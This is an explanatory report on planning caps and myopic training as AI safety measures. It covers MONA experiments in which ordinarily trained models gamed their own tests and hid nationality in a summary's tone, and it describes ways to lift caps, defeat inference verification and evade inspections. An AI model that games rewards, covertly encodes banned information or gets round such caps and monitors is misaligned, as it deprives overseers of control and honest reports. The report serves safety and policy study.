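The theorem covers only what the objective rewards at one step, not the policy that training produces or any selection outside the objective. If a developer chose between MONA agents by their results over whole episodes, later rewards would affect that choice, much as they did in the prisoner's dilemma. Even where the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for example by making a bad action look promising.

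### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they designed to invite multi-step hacks. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model less capable than newer ones, and had only two steps per episode.

In the programming environment, the model first wrote tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem, and then for code that passed its own tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to satisfy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code.

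The other language-model task was to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model rewrote each application to leave the nationality out, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it emphasised how little income the applicant had to spare. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

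One experiment suggests that the monitor was not to blame for the coded summaries. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed the information through tone instead. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, and that this tendency affected what it tried.

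The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with one box. Agents that optimised over long horizons learned to do this, but the fully myopic MONA agent did not. When MONA training began with an agent that already blocked the camera, the agent stopped doing so.

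The approval in the grid came from the value function of a policy that already behaved well. With perfect approval, a horizon of one step was enough. When the researchers added noise to imitate a worse overseer, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but it hacked again if the horizon was too long. The longer horizons use a variant of MONA that counts rewards for a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones. This is a cut-off like a depth cap, but it applies during training.

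What the model learned depended heavily on the source of the approval. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the summary, and the result served as the approval, replacing the overseer's prediction of whether the summary would help. The model soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. The approval now carried information about outcomes, but training was as myopic as before, so confirming that γ was 0 would not have revealed the problem.

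In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various forms of collusion but never settled on one, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent and no useful comparison to make.

### What MONA leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues state that the method removes a training incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee a policy without them. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to earn reward for some other reason, and then need only a short horizon to complete the hack. A shorter horizon also doesn't always make an agent less effective. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

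A model can also retain longer-term dispositions from earlier training. Language models learn to predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model that a developer has given a stable "character" may, because of that character, favour hacks that the later, myopic training never rewarded. A low γ in the last stage of training is also weak evidence that a model is short-sighted if it has already learned from large amounts of human writing, much of it about long-term plans. Tests of the finished model's preferences, which a later section covers, provide separate evidence.

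MONA also has a drawback, which is that overseers cannot approve a good plan if they don't see its merits. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. They think the systems of 2025 did not yet need MONA, and they present it as preparation for systems whose hacks people can no longer detect.

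There is little independent evidence so far. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) repackaged the public code and checked the original comparison on the grid. The agent with ordinary training hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures come from data the MONA team released, so they confirm the earlier analysis but are not a new replication.

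Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. One classifier estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, another estimated the probability that it was hacking, and the difference between them was the reward. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath blames the poor performance on too little training. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval prevents it.

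### Networks that learn many horizons at once

Each agent discussed so far learned with a single discount factor. A network can also learn values for many discount factors at once, which may let someone choose the horizon when the system runs.

Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, gave a game-playing network a separate set of outputs for each of several values of γ. The outputs shared most of the network's layers. The aim was to reproduce *hyperbolic* discounting, which in its simplest form gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+t), and which fits people's changes of mind about delayed rewards better than a single γ does. The method relies on the identity

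$$\int_0^1 \gamma^{t}\, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

Averaging exponential discounting over all values of γ gives hyperbolic discounting, which a weighted sum of the network's outputs for different values of γ approximates. Training the network to produce the extra outputs often improved play on Atari games, even when the agent chose its actions using only one output. Developers therefore have a reason to train a network on long horizons even if it will act on a short one.

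Agent57, which DeepMind presented in 2020, was the first system to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a widely used Atari test set. Its network learns a family of policies, each with its own discount factor and level of exploration. At the start of each episode, a simple controller picks a policy based on how well each has done recently, so the agent's horizon can change from one episode to the next. In the skiing game, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end, and it helped to use a γ of 0.9999, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 10,000 steps. Using such a high value in every game made training unstable, so it was useful for the controller to be able to choose among discount factors.

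If a network has outputs for several discount factors, a low discount factor is as easy to remove as a depth cap. A deployer can switch from the outputs for γ = 0.5 to those for γ = 0.99 and restart the system. However, an inspector can see from the code which outputs the agent is using. The developer could delete the long-horizon outputs before release, but the shared layers would keep much of what they had learned from training those outputs, which may make the outputs easier to retrain.

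## Who can lift a planning cap, and at what cost

Lifting a planning cap takes almost no effort in a chess engine. Leela, the open-source version of AlphaZero, consists of a search program and a file of network weights. Its users can change the search settings in the menu of a chess interface, on the command line or in a text file, as Lc0's *Engine parameters*, a page of the project's documentation, explains. Programmers who run engines from their own code have it just as easy. The stopping conditions in python-chess' *Source code for chess.engine* include a set time, a set depth and a set number of *nodes*, the positions that the search examines. Each of these is optional and starts out empty, so a depth cap exists only if someone asks for one. (Depth here counts *plies*, or single moves by one player, so a cap of 4 plies covers two moves and two replies.)

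### One network at five search budgets

Testers usually limit nodes instead of depth, but a node limit also loosely restricts depth. Each pass of an AlphaZero-style search adds at most one position to the tree, one move beyond a position already there. Starting from an empty tree, 100 passes can reach at most 100 plies ahead. In practice they reach far fewer, because the search spreads them over many lines of play.

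Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small chess network from scratch and measured its strength at several search budgets against Stockfish 13, a leading engine, limited to fixed numbers of nodes. Strength is given in Elo points. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. The last column follows from the ratings.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Expected score against the budget one row up |
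|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 69% |

The weights are the same in every row. The network plays like a club player without search and is stronger than any human with 100,000 searches. At that largest setting, each move takes an estimated five seconds or less on one consumer graphics card.

Each rating comes from 100 games and is uncertain by about 50 points either way. A second set of games at 100 searches gave a rating of 2,328, compared with 2,456 in the first. The runs with the two largest budgets also examined several positions at once, so the table compares practical settings and does not isolate the effect of depth.

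Meloni (2021) found a similar jump at the low end in an older test, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, whose ratings Braun used to calibrate the scale. A Leela network rated above 2,200 at one node per move and about 3,000 at 100 nodes. In a comment under the article, a reader describes capping depth instead of nodes. Stockfish 15, held to a depth of 4, played at about 1,700 to 1,900, while full-strength Stockfish was rated at 3,500 or more. The reader's test was informal and the scales differ, but a gap that large leaves little doubt that a tight depth cap greatly weakens a chess engine.

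A cap reduces playing strength less when the network is better. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared two Leela networks of nearly equal size, each playing its top-rated move without search. The older design was rated 2,096 and the newer one 2,374. Letting the newer network examine the position after each legal move, a one-ply cap, raised its rating to 2,466 but took about twenty times the computation. (These ratings use a different scale from Braun's.) In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), another Leela network, also without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. If a regulator had banned search when the older network was current, the capped engine would have become almost 300 points stronger under the same cap once the newer network came out.

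### The reward for lifting it

Elo gains are hard to achieve at the top of computer chess. The new network design added just over 100 points to Leela's strength with full search, and Monroe and colleagues note that 14 months of work on Stockfish, between versions 16 and 17, added about 46. In Braun's test, going from 10,000 searches to 100,000 added 137 points, and going from 100 to 1,000 added 469. Gains measured in different tests are not strictly comparable, but a user who wants stronger play will get more from raising the search setting than from waiting a year for the next version.

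Returns diminish as the search budget grows, so deployers under the tightest caps have the most to gain from lifting them. A deployer held to 100 searches loses about 800 points compared with the largest budget. At 10,000 searches the loss is 137 points, and the deployer might not bother to lift the cap.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) had earlier measured how search and training substitute for each other. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied their search at run time from 1 to 512 nodes. Larger searches made a fixed network substantially stronger, up to a plateau. On the largest board, ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much at run time.

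This exchange rate affects a safety cap in both directions. A developer who must cut run-time computation to a fifteenth can keep the same strength by training ten times as much, at least until the search is down to a single node. A deployer who cannot do more training can make up for it with search. For example, Braun's smallest network has a thirteenth of the main network's parameters, but at 100,000 searches per move it reached 2,873, close to what the main network achieved with 1,000 searches per move.

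Language models have a similar setting. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and several developers let customers choose how much effort the model spends on this. More effort often helps on hard problems. But the length of the text measures computation, not how far ahead the model plans, because a model can write ten pages about its next action or describe a ten-year plan in one sentence. The chess figures therefore show why deployers might want to lift a limit on run-time computation, but they do not predict what a language-model agent would gain from a higher cap on planning depth.

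### Two ways to undo a low discount factor

A deployer who has a model trained at γ = 0.5 and wants a patient one can put a planner around it or train it further.

Suppose the earlier project, which yields R at step 8, needs eight correct actions in a row. The model values it at 0.004R, but a planner that searches eight steps ahead without discounting would count the full R and wouldn't need the model's short-sighted leaf values. With four possible actions at each step, the planner has 65,536 sequences to check, which is easy with a fast and accurate world model. At twenty steps there are about a trillion. A planner can skip most of them if it has a network to guide the search, but one trained at γ = 0.5 would direct it towards quick rewards and away from the project. This route suits deployers who need a few more steps of foresight and already have a good simulator.

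Further training can reach longer horizons, but it requires experience in which long projects succeed. A developer who kept the states, actions and rewards recorded in the original training can reuse them with a new γ under methods such as Q-learning. But a short-sighted agent seldom starts long projects, so its records will contain few successes, and perhaps none. If the agent instead tries actions at random, it will complete the eight-step project about once in 65,536 attempts. A few recorded examples of people finishing the project would make most of those attempts unnecessary.

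Time can be a bigger obstacle than computing power. If a reward arrives a month after the actions that earned it, each trial takes a month unless the deployer has a simulator. Running a thousand trials in parallel yields more data, but the agent still can't learn from any of them until the month is over.

Chess avoids all these difficulties. The rules are a perfect simulator, a game takes seconds, and the only reward comes at the end, after about 104 plies on average in Braun's run. The run took two and a half days on a rented machine with eight graphics cards and cost $43.20, not counting the experiments that led to the recipe. Braun published the code and settings, which include a form of discounting. It softens the result assigned to positions far from the end of a game so that the network prefers quicker wins. Someone else could change this setting and train a new network for about the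 same price. So $43 is roughly the most it would cost to replace a chess engine trained to have a short horizon with one that has a long horizon.

No such ceiling applies to a large language model, which most deployers cannot afford to retrain from scratch. They would have to fine-tune it, which means training the existing model a little further. Fine-tuning is effective at removing some trained-in restrictions. Users of open-weight language models regularly use it to remove a model's refusals to answer certain requests, then publish the altered copies.

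How easily fine-tuning can remove a short horizon depends on how the model acquired it. A model that refuses to answer a question usually still contains the information needed to answer it, so fine-tuning only has to change whether the model gives the answer. The same may be true of a language model that learned about long-term plans from human writing and went through myopic training only at the end. But an agent trained at γ = 0.5 from its first step never learned which early moves lead to distant rewards, so it would need further training to learn them.

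Some researchers try to make models resist later fine-tuning, so that an attacker needs more data and more attempts. This defence suits aims such as keeping a model from learning how to make a particular weapon, because the training data an attacker would use are recognisable. Training that lengthens a model's planning horizon is harder to single out because it also has legitimate uses. For example, a company might use delayed rewards to teach a model to manage its warehouse over a whole season. A defence that blocked such training would also block much of the ordinary customisation that makes open weights useful.

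### The developer

The developer can change any run-time setting at will. It may also have the easiest way to undo a low discount factor, which is to restore an earlier copy of the model. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training. If myopic training came last, as it would when a developer applies MONA to a finished language model, the copy saved just before it never had the short horizon. Restoring that copy loses any useful skills the last stage taught, but it requires no new data or delayed rewards.

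Deleting the earlier copies would close off this route, but an outsider would find it hard to confirm the deletion because nobody can show that no other copy exists.

### Customers of a hosted model

A customer who reaches a model through the developer's servers cannot edit its planner or its weights. Hosting is the strongest practical way to keep a cap in place, but a customer can still get around the cap by planning outside the server.

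Suppose a company offered Braun's network online without search. Customers send in a position and get back an expected result and a probability for each move. The service has a planning cap of zero, and playing directly from its answers gives a rating of 1,658. But a customer who knows the rules of chess can run their own search program and send the server every position the search needs to evaluate. With 100 requests per move, the combined system is rated about 2,456.

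The company could return only the chosen move, without the evaluations. The customer could still request moves for one position after another and play out whole lines, although this would take more requests. Limiting the number of requests would help more. Searching 100,000 positions per move would take about five million requests in a game of average length, and the company would notice. A customer searching 100 positions per move would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary busy customer.

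Outside chess, the customer may have no exact rules to search with, but can still split a long project into pieces short enough for the cap. An agent with a cap of five steps will never start a project that yields its reward at step 20. But if the customer sets four goals in turn, each five steps away with its own reward, the agent will complete all four. The foresight then comes from whoever chose the goals. That may be acceptable when a person chose them, since that person understands the plan. If another AI system chose them, the two systems together form a long-range planner that neither cap covers.

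A trained-in short horizon can be bypassed in the same way, but a customer using a model hosted by its developer has little chance of removing it. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer supplies the data and the developer trains a private copy. Because the developer runs the training, it can inspect the data, test the result and refuse the job.

### Deployers and members of the public with their own copy

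Once the weights are on a deployer's own machines, the cap has no technical protection. Even if the developer has locked the planning software, the deployer can write or download another planner and connect it to the same network. This takes a competent programmer, though not in chess, where good search programs are free.

Undoing a low discount factor is harder than lifting a planning cap, but a business may be well placed to do it. The model must be retrained on examples of long-delayed rewards. These are scarce, though a retailer or a hospital has years of records that connect early decisions with late results. The deployer also needs hardware that can train the model as well as run it, and staff who can train it without damaging its other skills.

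A member of the public with open weights usually has less money and fewer records than the developer. But the strength of the safeguard depends on how much the first successful removal costs, because once someone has retrained a short-sighted model and published the new weights, everyone else can download the patient version. A trained-in limit on an open model therefore has to withstand the most capable and determined person who wants to remove it. The developer also cannot recall the model or suspend the account of someone who keeps trying.

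Developers of open language models often release the *base model*, which has been through only the first stage of training, alongside the finished one. If a later stage introduced the short horizon, the public can avoid it as the developer can, by starting from the base model.

### Locks, licences and compute thresholds

A developer could try to build the cap into hardware. A sealed device that runs only software with the developer's digital signature could limit a planner to five steps, if the weights exist nowhere outside such devices. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.

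A simpler lock would limit how much a chip may compute, but this does not fix the planning depth. A compute budget that covers every line of a chess game to a depth of four steps would also cover a few chosen lines to a depth of forty. A smaller network could search even deeper on the same budget. Limits on thinking time also weaken as each new generation of hardware searches more positions per second.

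Licence terms can forbid a deployer from raising a cap, and a company with a reputation and assets to lose may well comply. But the developer must discover a breach before it can sue, and a changed setting on a private server leaves no trace outside. An open-source licence allows users to raise the cap, because it gives every user the right to modify the software.

Existing law addresses training more than run-time settings. California's statute on frontier AI, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not the computing power a model uses when it runs. If a developer had trained a short-sighted model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, using another 2 × 10²⁵ to train it to plan further ahead would make it a frontier model. Raising a planning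 cap from 5 steps to 500 would add nothing to the count.

A definition of this kind misses some of the capability that comes from search. If Jones's exchange rate for Hex held more widely, a model at a tenth of the threshold could match one at the threshold by using about fifteen times as much computation at run time. A figure from a board game can't give a precise estimate for frontier models, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

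### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, raises the question of whether a capped system would count as a capable one. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

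Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of tasks. A system with a planning cap would still be covered if lifting the cap restored such abilities, since few modifications are easier than changing a setting. A system trained to have a short horizon might not be covered, depending on what "easily" means and whether the developer had also published a base model without the limit.

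The other definition covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". It mentions planning but omits the phrase about easy modification. A developer could therefore argue that a system limited to planning five steps ahead lacks the ability to make such a plan. A regulator could answer that the system has the ability and the developer has only switched it off.

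The bill's text may differ from the summary. Cappelletti describes the bill's definition as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and mentions neither matching that ability nor easy modification. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes it similarly. If the bill lacks the phrase about modification, a removable cap could offer more legal protection than the summary suggests.

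Other parts of the bill would narrow that protection. Del Schlangen, in a critical opinion article for Reason in November 2026, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions, which could cover an agent changing its own planning cap.

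None of these five traits refers to how far ahead a system plans. A cap would matter only if it removed one of them, and it probably would not remove some, such as deception, which can take a single step. Automating research takes many steps, so a short cap might keep an agent from doing so. But the bill refers to "capacity", and a court could decide that an agent still has a capacity if its owner can restore it by editing a number. Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because its sponsors have said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If the bill does cover those systems, developers would have a strong reason to present caps as a way of complying.

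The ban on possession would cover people whom a ban on deployment would miss, such as someone who keeps downloaded weights on a home computer and has not yet lifted the cap. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Recklessness generally means ignoring a known risk. A developer that published a capped model with its planning code could hardly claim not to know that others might raise the cap.

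The bill would also require developers to submit plans before building advanced systems and to get approval from a new federal department before releasing them. The department could make a planning cap a condition of approval. But a deployer could raise the cap after release, so approval would have to come with checks on systems in use. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the bill provides for monitoring frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and for up to 20 years in prison for anyone who tries to circumvent the prohibitions.

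## How to check that a planning cap is in force

A regulator that made a planning cap a condition of approval would have to decide what its inspectors should measure. They could measure how many steps ahead the planner searches, how many states it examines, how much computation it uses per decision, or how many actions the agent takes before a person must approve the next one. A limit on one of these does not determine the others.

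### Depth, states, computation and actions

Suppose a planner can choose among three actions in every state. A complete search five steps deep examines 363 states after the starting one, including 3⁵, or 243, leaves. A planner that considers fewer actions in each state can search much deeper while examining the same number of states.

| How the planner searches | Depth it reaches with 363 states |
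|---|---|
| Tries all three actions everywhere | 5 |
| Tries only two actions everywhere | 7 |
| Keeps the three best states at each level and tries all three actions from each | 41 |
| Follows a single line | 363 |

If a project yields its reward at step 8, the first two searches cannot reach it, but the other two can if they keep the right branches. A depth cap likewise does not limit how many states a planner examines or how much compute it uses on each. With a cap of five, a planner can examine five states or 363, and an evaluator ten times as large can use about ten times as much compute per state.

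The "depth" setting in chess engines is not a firm limit. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the engine drops most lines early and follows important ones, such as checks, beyond the stated depth. At depth 50, version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per position on average, or roughly 640 million positions in total. A complete search with 30 moves per position would examine about as many in six plies. An inspector should therefore define the cap as the greatest distance between the present state and any state the planner examines, and measure that distance directly.

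The safety argument depends on planning depth, because the cap is supposed to stop the agent from pursuing rewards beyond that depth. But depth is hard to define for a language-model agent that plans in prose, because its steps vary widely in size. Actions such as sending an email or calling another program are easier to count.

### Osogami's limit on autonomous action

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention. The EU's AI Act and California's statute on frontier AI both rely on training compute instead. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Osogami objects that relying on training compute misses agents whose abilities come largely from computation at run time, such as tree search.

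Osogami gives four reasons why limiting run-time computation would not be enough. Researchers know less about how ability grows with run-time computation than with training computation. Several operators may run the same randomised search without knowing of one another, and the more operators there are, the more likely it is that one search finds a dangerous shortcut. An agent can save the results of one run for use in another, so it is unclear what counts as a single run. An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what once took a long search.

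Saved results can also extend a planner's foresight beyond its cap. Suppose a planner with a cap of five steps stores the values it computes and later uses them as leaf values. When it searches from a state five steps earlier, it counts rewards up to ten steps away, although neither search went deeper than five. Repeating this adds five more steps each time.

Osogami prefers to count actions because designers choose which actions an agent can take and the agent can record each one, while nobody can observe the whole state of the world. Designers can also exclude actions that are dangerous on their own, such as launching a nuclear weapon. To control dangerous combinations, Osogami suggests letting agents take up to T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T−1 actions carries very low risk. An agent that needs more than T actions would have to consult a person.

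Developers or deployers would give a regulator a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent would count its own actions and stop at the limit, and the law would penalise developers and deployers who broke the rules.

The inference from T−1 to T is the weak point. As with planning caps, tests at seven steps may not reveal a danger that appears at eight. A developer also cannot test every sequence, since 20 permitted actions give 1.28 billion sequences of seven. Osogami also warns that advanced agents may recognise tests and behave harmlessly until deployment, which would undermine the evidence about short sequences as well.

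How strict the cap is also depends on what counts as an action. Osogami would allow the count to leave out steps with negligible outside effects, such as generating a single token. A developer who wants a looser limit has a reason to define actions broadly, so that "run this script" is one action even if the script sends a thousand messages. Osogami replies that an agent is not ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out many coding agents, which write and run their own programs.

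When agents work together, Osogami would count their actions jointly, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Osogami also leaves open how to ensure that an agent stops at its limit, and accepts that malicious operators could get around the limit.

An action limit, even if perfectly enforced, would not restrict how far ahead an agent plans. An agent allowed only five actions can still choose them for their effects 500 steps later. A planning cap does not limit how long an agent operates, so a capped planner like Holtman's can keep acting indefinitely. A regulator worried about both long plans and long periods without supervision would need both an action limit and a planning cap.

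*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related proposal, that third parties certify that an agent acts at a given level of autonomy and no higher. But *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. A certificate would therefore soon be out of date unless someone rechecked the setting.

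### Reading the code

An inspector with the source code of a simple planner can find the loop that extends the search and read the number at which it stops. The inspector must also check that no other code extends the search and that each pass through the loop covers only one step. If the world model predicts ten steps at a time, a loop that runs five times looks fifty steps ahead. The inspector can also see in the code whether leaf values are zero, come from an evaluator or come from earlier searches, but can't see hidden search or how far ahead the networks were trained to value rewards. Later sections cover both.

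The inspector must then confirm that the operator is running the same code. Chess programmers have a quick test for this. *Creating my first test*, a page in Stockfish's testing documentation, tells contributors to run a built-in benchmark and use the total number of positions searched, such as 4,190,940, as the program's signature. Most changes to the search alter this total. *Proper Engine Testing*, a guide for engine programmers, recommends including unusual positions in the benchmark, such as ones with only one legal move.

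An inspector could build the program from the reviewed code and compare its benchmark total with that of the operator's copy. A match would be good evidence that the two copies search in the same way, but not that the cap is in force. If the benchmark sets its own search limits, the total will be the same whatever cap the operator uses outside the benchmark.

*Secure boot*, a hardware feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, would give stronger assurance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest using it to make chips keep signed records of their work. They pair it with *Confidential Computing*, which can let an inspector test a developer's model and code without being able to copy them. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could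 break current versions.

### Metering the running system

An inspector who can measure a running system but cannot read its code can set an upper bound on its planning depth. If a world model predicts one step per call, looking five steps ahead takes five calls in a row, because each prediction depends on the one before. If each call takes at least 1 millisecond and the agent must act within 5 milliseconds, it cannot search deeper than five steps. With enough parallel hardware, it could still examine all 363 states within those five steps, because it can process all the states at each level at the same time.

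The bound is much weaker for a planner that examines states one at a time. Such a planner needs 363 milliseconds to complete the search, and in that time it could instead follow a single sequence of actions for 363 steps. A time limit also stops working as a depth cap if the operator lets the planner keep searching between decisions.

Existing meters are too coarse to check a planning cap. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed hardware mechanisms and found that regulators could already use cloud billing records and rough power monitoring. These can reveal a large training run but not the depth of a single search. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already count their own operations, but Ansari notes that the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware, so an operator might tamper with them. Ansari cites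 an estimate that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring clock cycles, which would show total computation but not planning depth. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more capable mechanism, a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a second processor, which monitors everything going in and out. This processor could sign statements about the chip's work and enforce rules on it. In principle, it could count calls to the world model and block the sixth in a row, but it would first have to identify which calls belong to the planner.

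### Checking from outside

Customers of a hosted system receive only its answers, so they need evidence that the declared program produced them. Providers do not always run what they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. Hidden reasoning makes checking harder. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) is about providers that overstate how much reasoning a model did because they charge for it, whereas a provider under a planning cap would have a reason to understate the amount.

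*Inference verification* is a set of methods for checking that a declared model produced a given output. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, present one called Token-DiFR. It makes use of the way language models choose words. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. A *seed*, a number that both sides know, determines the noise. The check then runs as follows:

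1. The provider generates an answer with the declared model, settings and seed.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through a trusted copy of the model. Because the text already exists, the copy can process all the tokens at once, typically three to five times faster than generating them.
3. For each token, the verifier adds the same noise to the copy's scores and finds the token that the copy would have picked.
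4. If the two tokens match, the verifier records a zero. Otherwise, it records how far the provider's token fell short of the copy's choice.
5. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and flags the provider if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

Different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier cannot require identical text, although in practice more than 98% of tokens match. Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models and judged detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000. With mixed hardware, the standard score missed a small increase in randomness in the largest model. The method requires no extra computing from providers, and verifiers can limit their own by checking a random sample of answers.

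An earlier method relies less on the text and more on evidence from inside the model. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. A verifier recomputes the values and compares them. This adds 0.26 milliseconds per token, and it produced no false positives or negatives in the settings tested. However, the method shows only that the declared model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could use a deep planner to choose an answer, run the declared model over the finished text and submit valid values.

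Token-DiFR makes this much harder, because the text must also match the sampling noise generated from the seed. But the verifier has to control the seed. Otherwise, a provider could generate answers from a thousand seeds, pick the best one and report its seed.

Both methods require the verifier to have the model's weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, offers a way to check closed models. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment that fixes the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule without revealing them. Each answer then comes with a proof based on randomly chosen pieces of the computation. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, the chance of catching it with k samples is

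$$1-(1-\sigma)^k$$

By default, the threshold σ is one half and the proof uses 315 samples. It is then extremely hard to falsify half or more of the computation undetected, but a provider that falsifies slightly less can pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. In one test with a less demanding setting, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor, while checking such a proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a faster method that added less than 1% to the provider's running time on a 13-billion-parameter model, but it does not prove that the whole computation was correct.

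None of these methods covers a planner that calls the model repeatedly. If the planner makes a thousand calls to build one long plan, every call can pass the check, because the declared model answered each one. To check the cap, the verifier would have to rerun the whole planner and know that the provider had disclosed every call.

A valid proof also doesn't show what other copies of the AI are doing. Song states that a proof shows only that the provider has a computation that follows the rules, not which machine ran which computation. The provider could therefore run a capped copy for inspectors and an uncapped one elsewhere.

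Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking an organisation's declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing as separate tasks. To rule out undeclared computing, they would compare declared work with the total capacity of known data centres and look for hidden data centres. Their plan covers uses of thousands of chips over several months, and much of the technology it needs does not exist yet. It would miss an uncapped planner like Braun's chess engine, which runs on one consumer graphics card. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology and might reveal such a planner if someone who knows about it is willing to talk.

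### Who can check, and how often

| Who checks | What they can confirm about the explicit planner | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector with the source code | Where the search stops and where leaf values come from | After every software update |
| Inspector with the running system | The cap in use and the depth of logged searches | Continuously or at random times |
| Cloud provider | Total computing time, but not depth | Continuously |
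| Outsider with the program, weights and seeds | Whether sampled decisions match the declared cap | Throughout use, on random decisions |
| Customer with answers alone | Almost nothing | |

Because the cap is easy to change, announced visits are nearly useless against an operator who intends to cheat. If the operator lifts the cap on a third of days, one unannounced visit has a one-in-three chance of falling on such a day. With twelve random visits over a year, the chance that at least one does is 99%. An operator who lifts the cap on only one day a year would probably escape all twelve.

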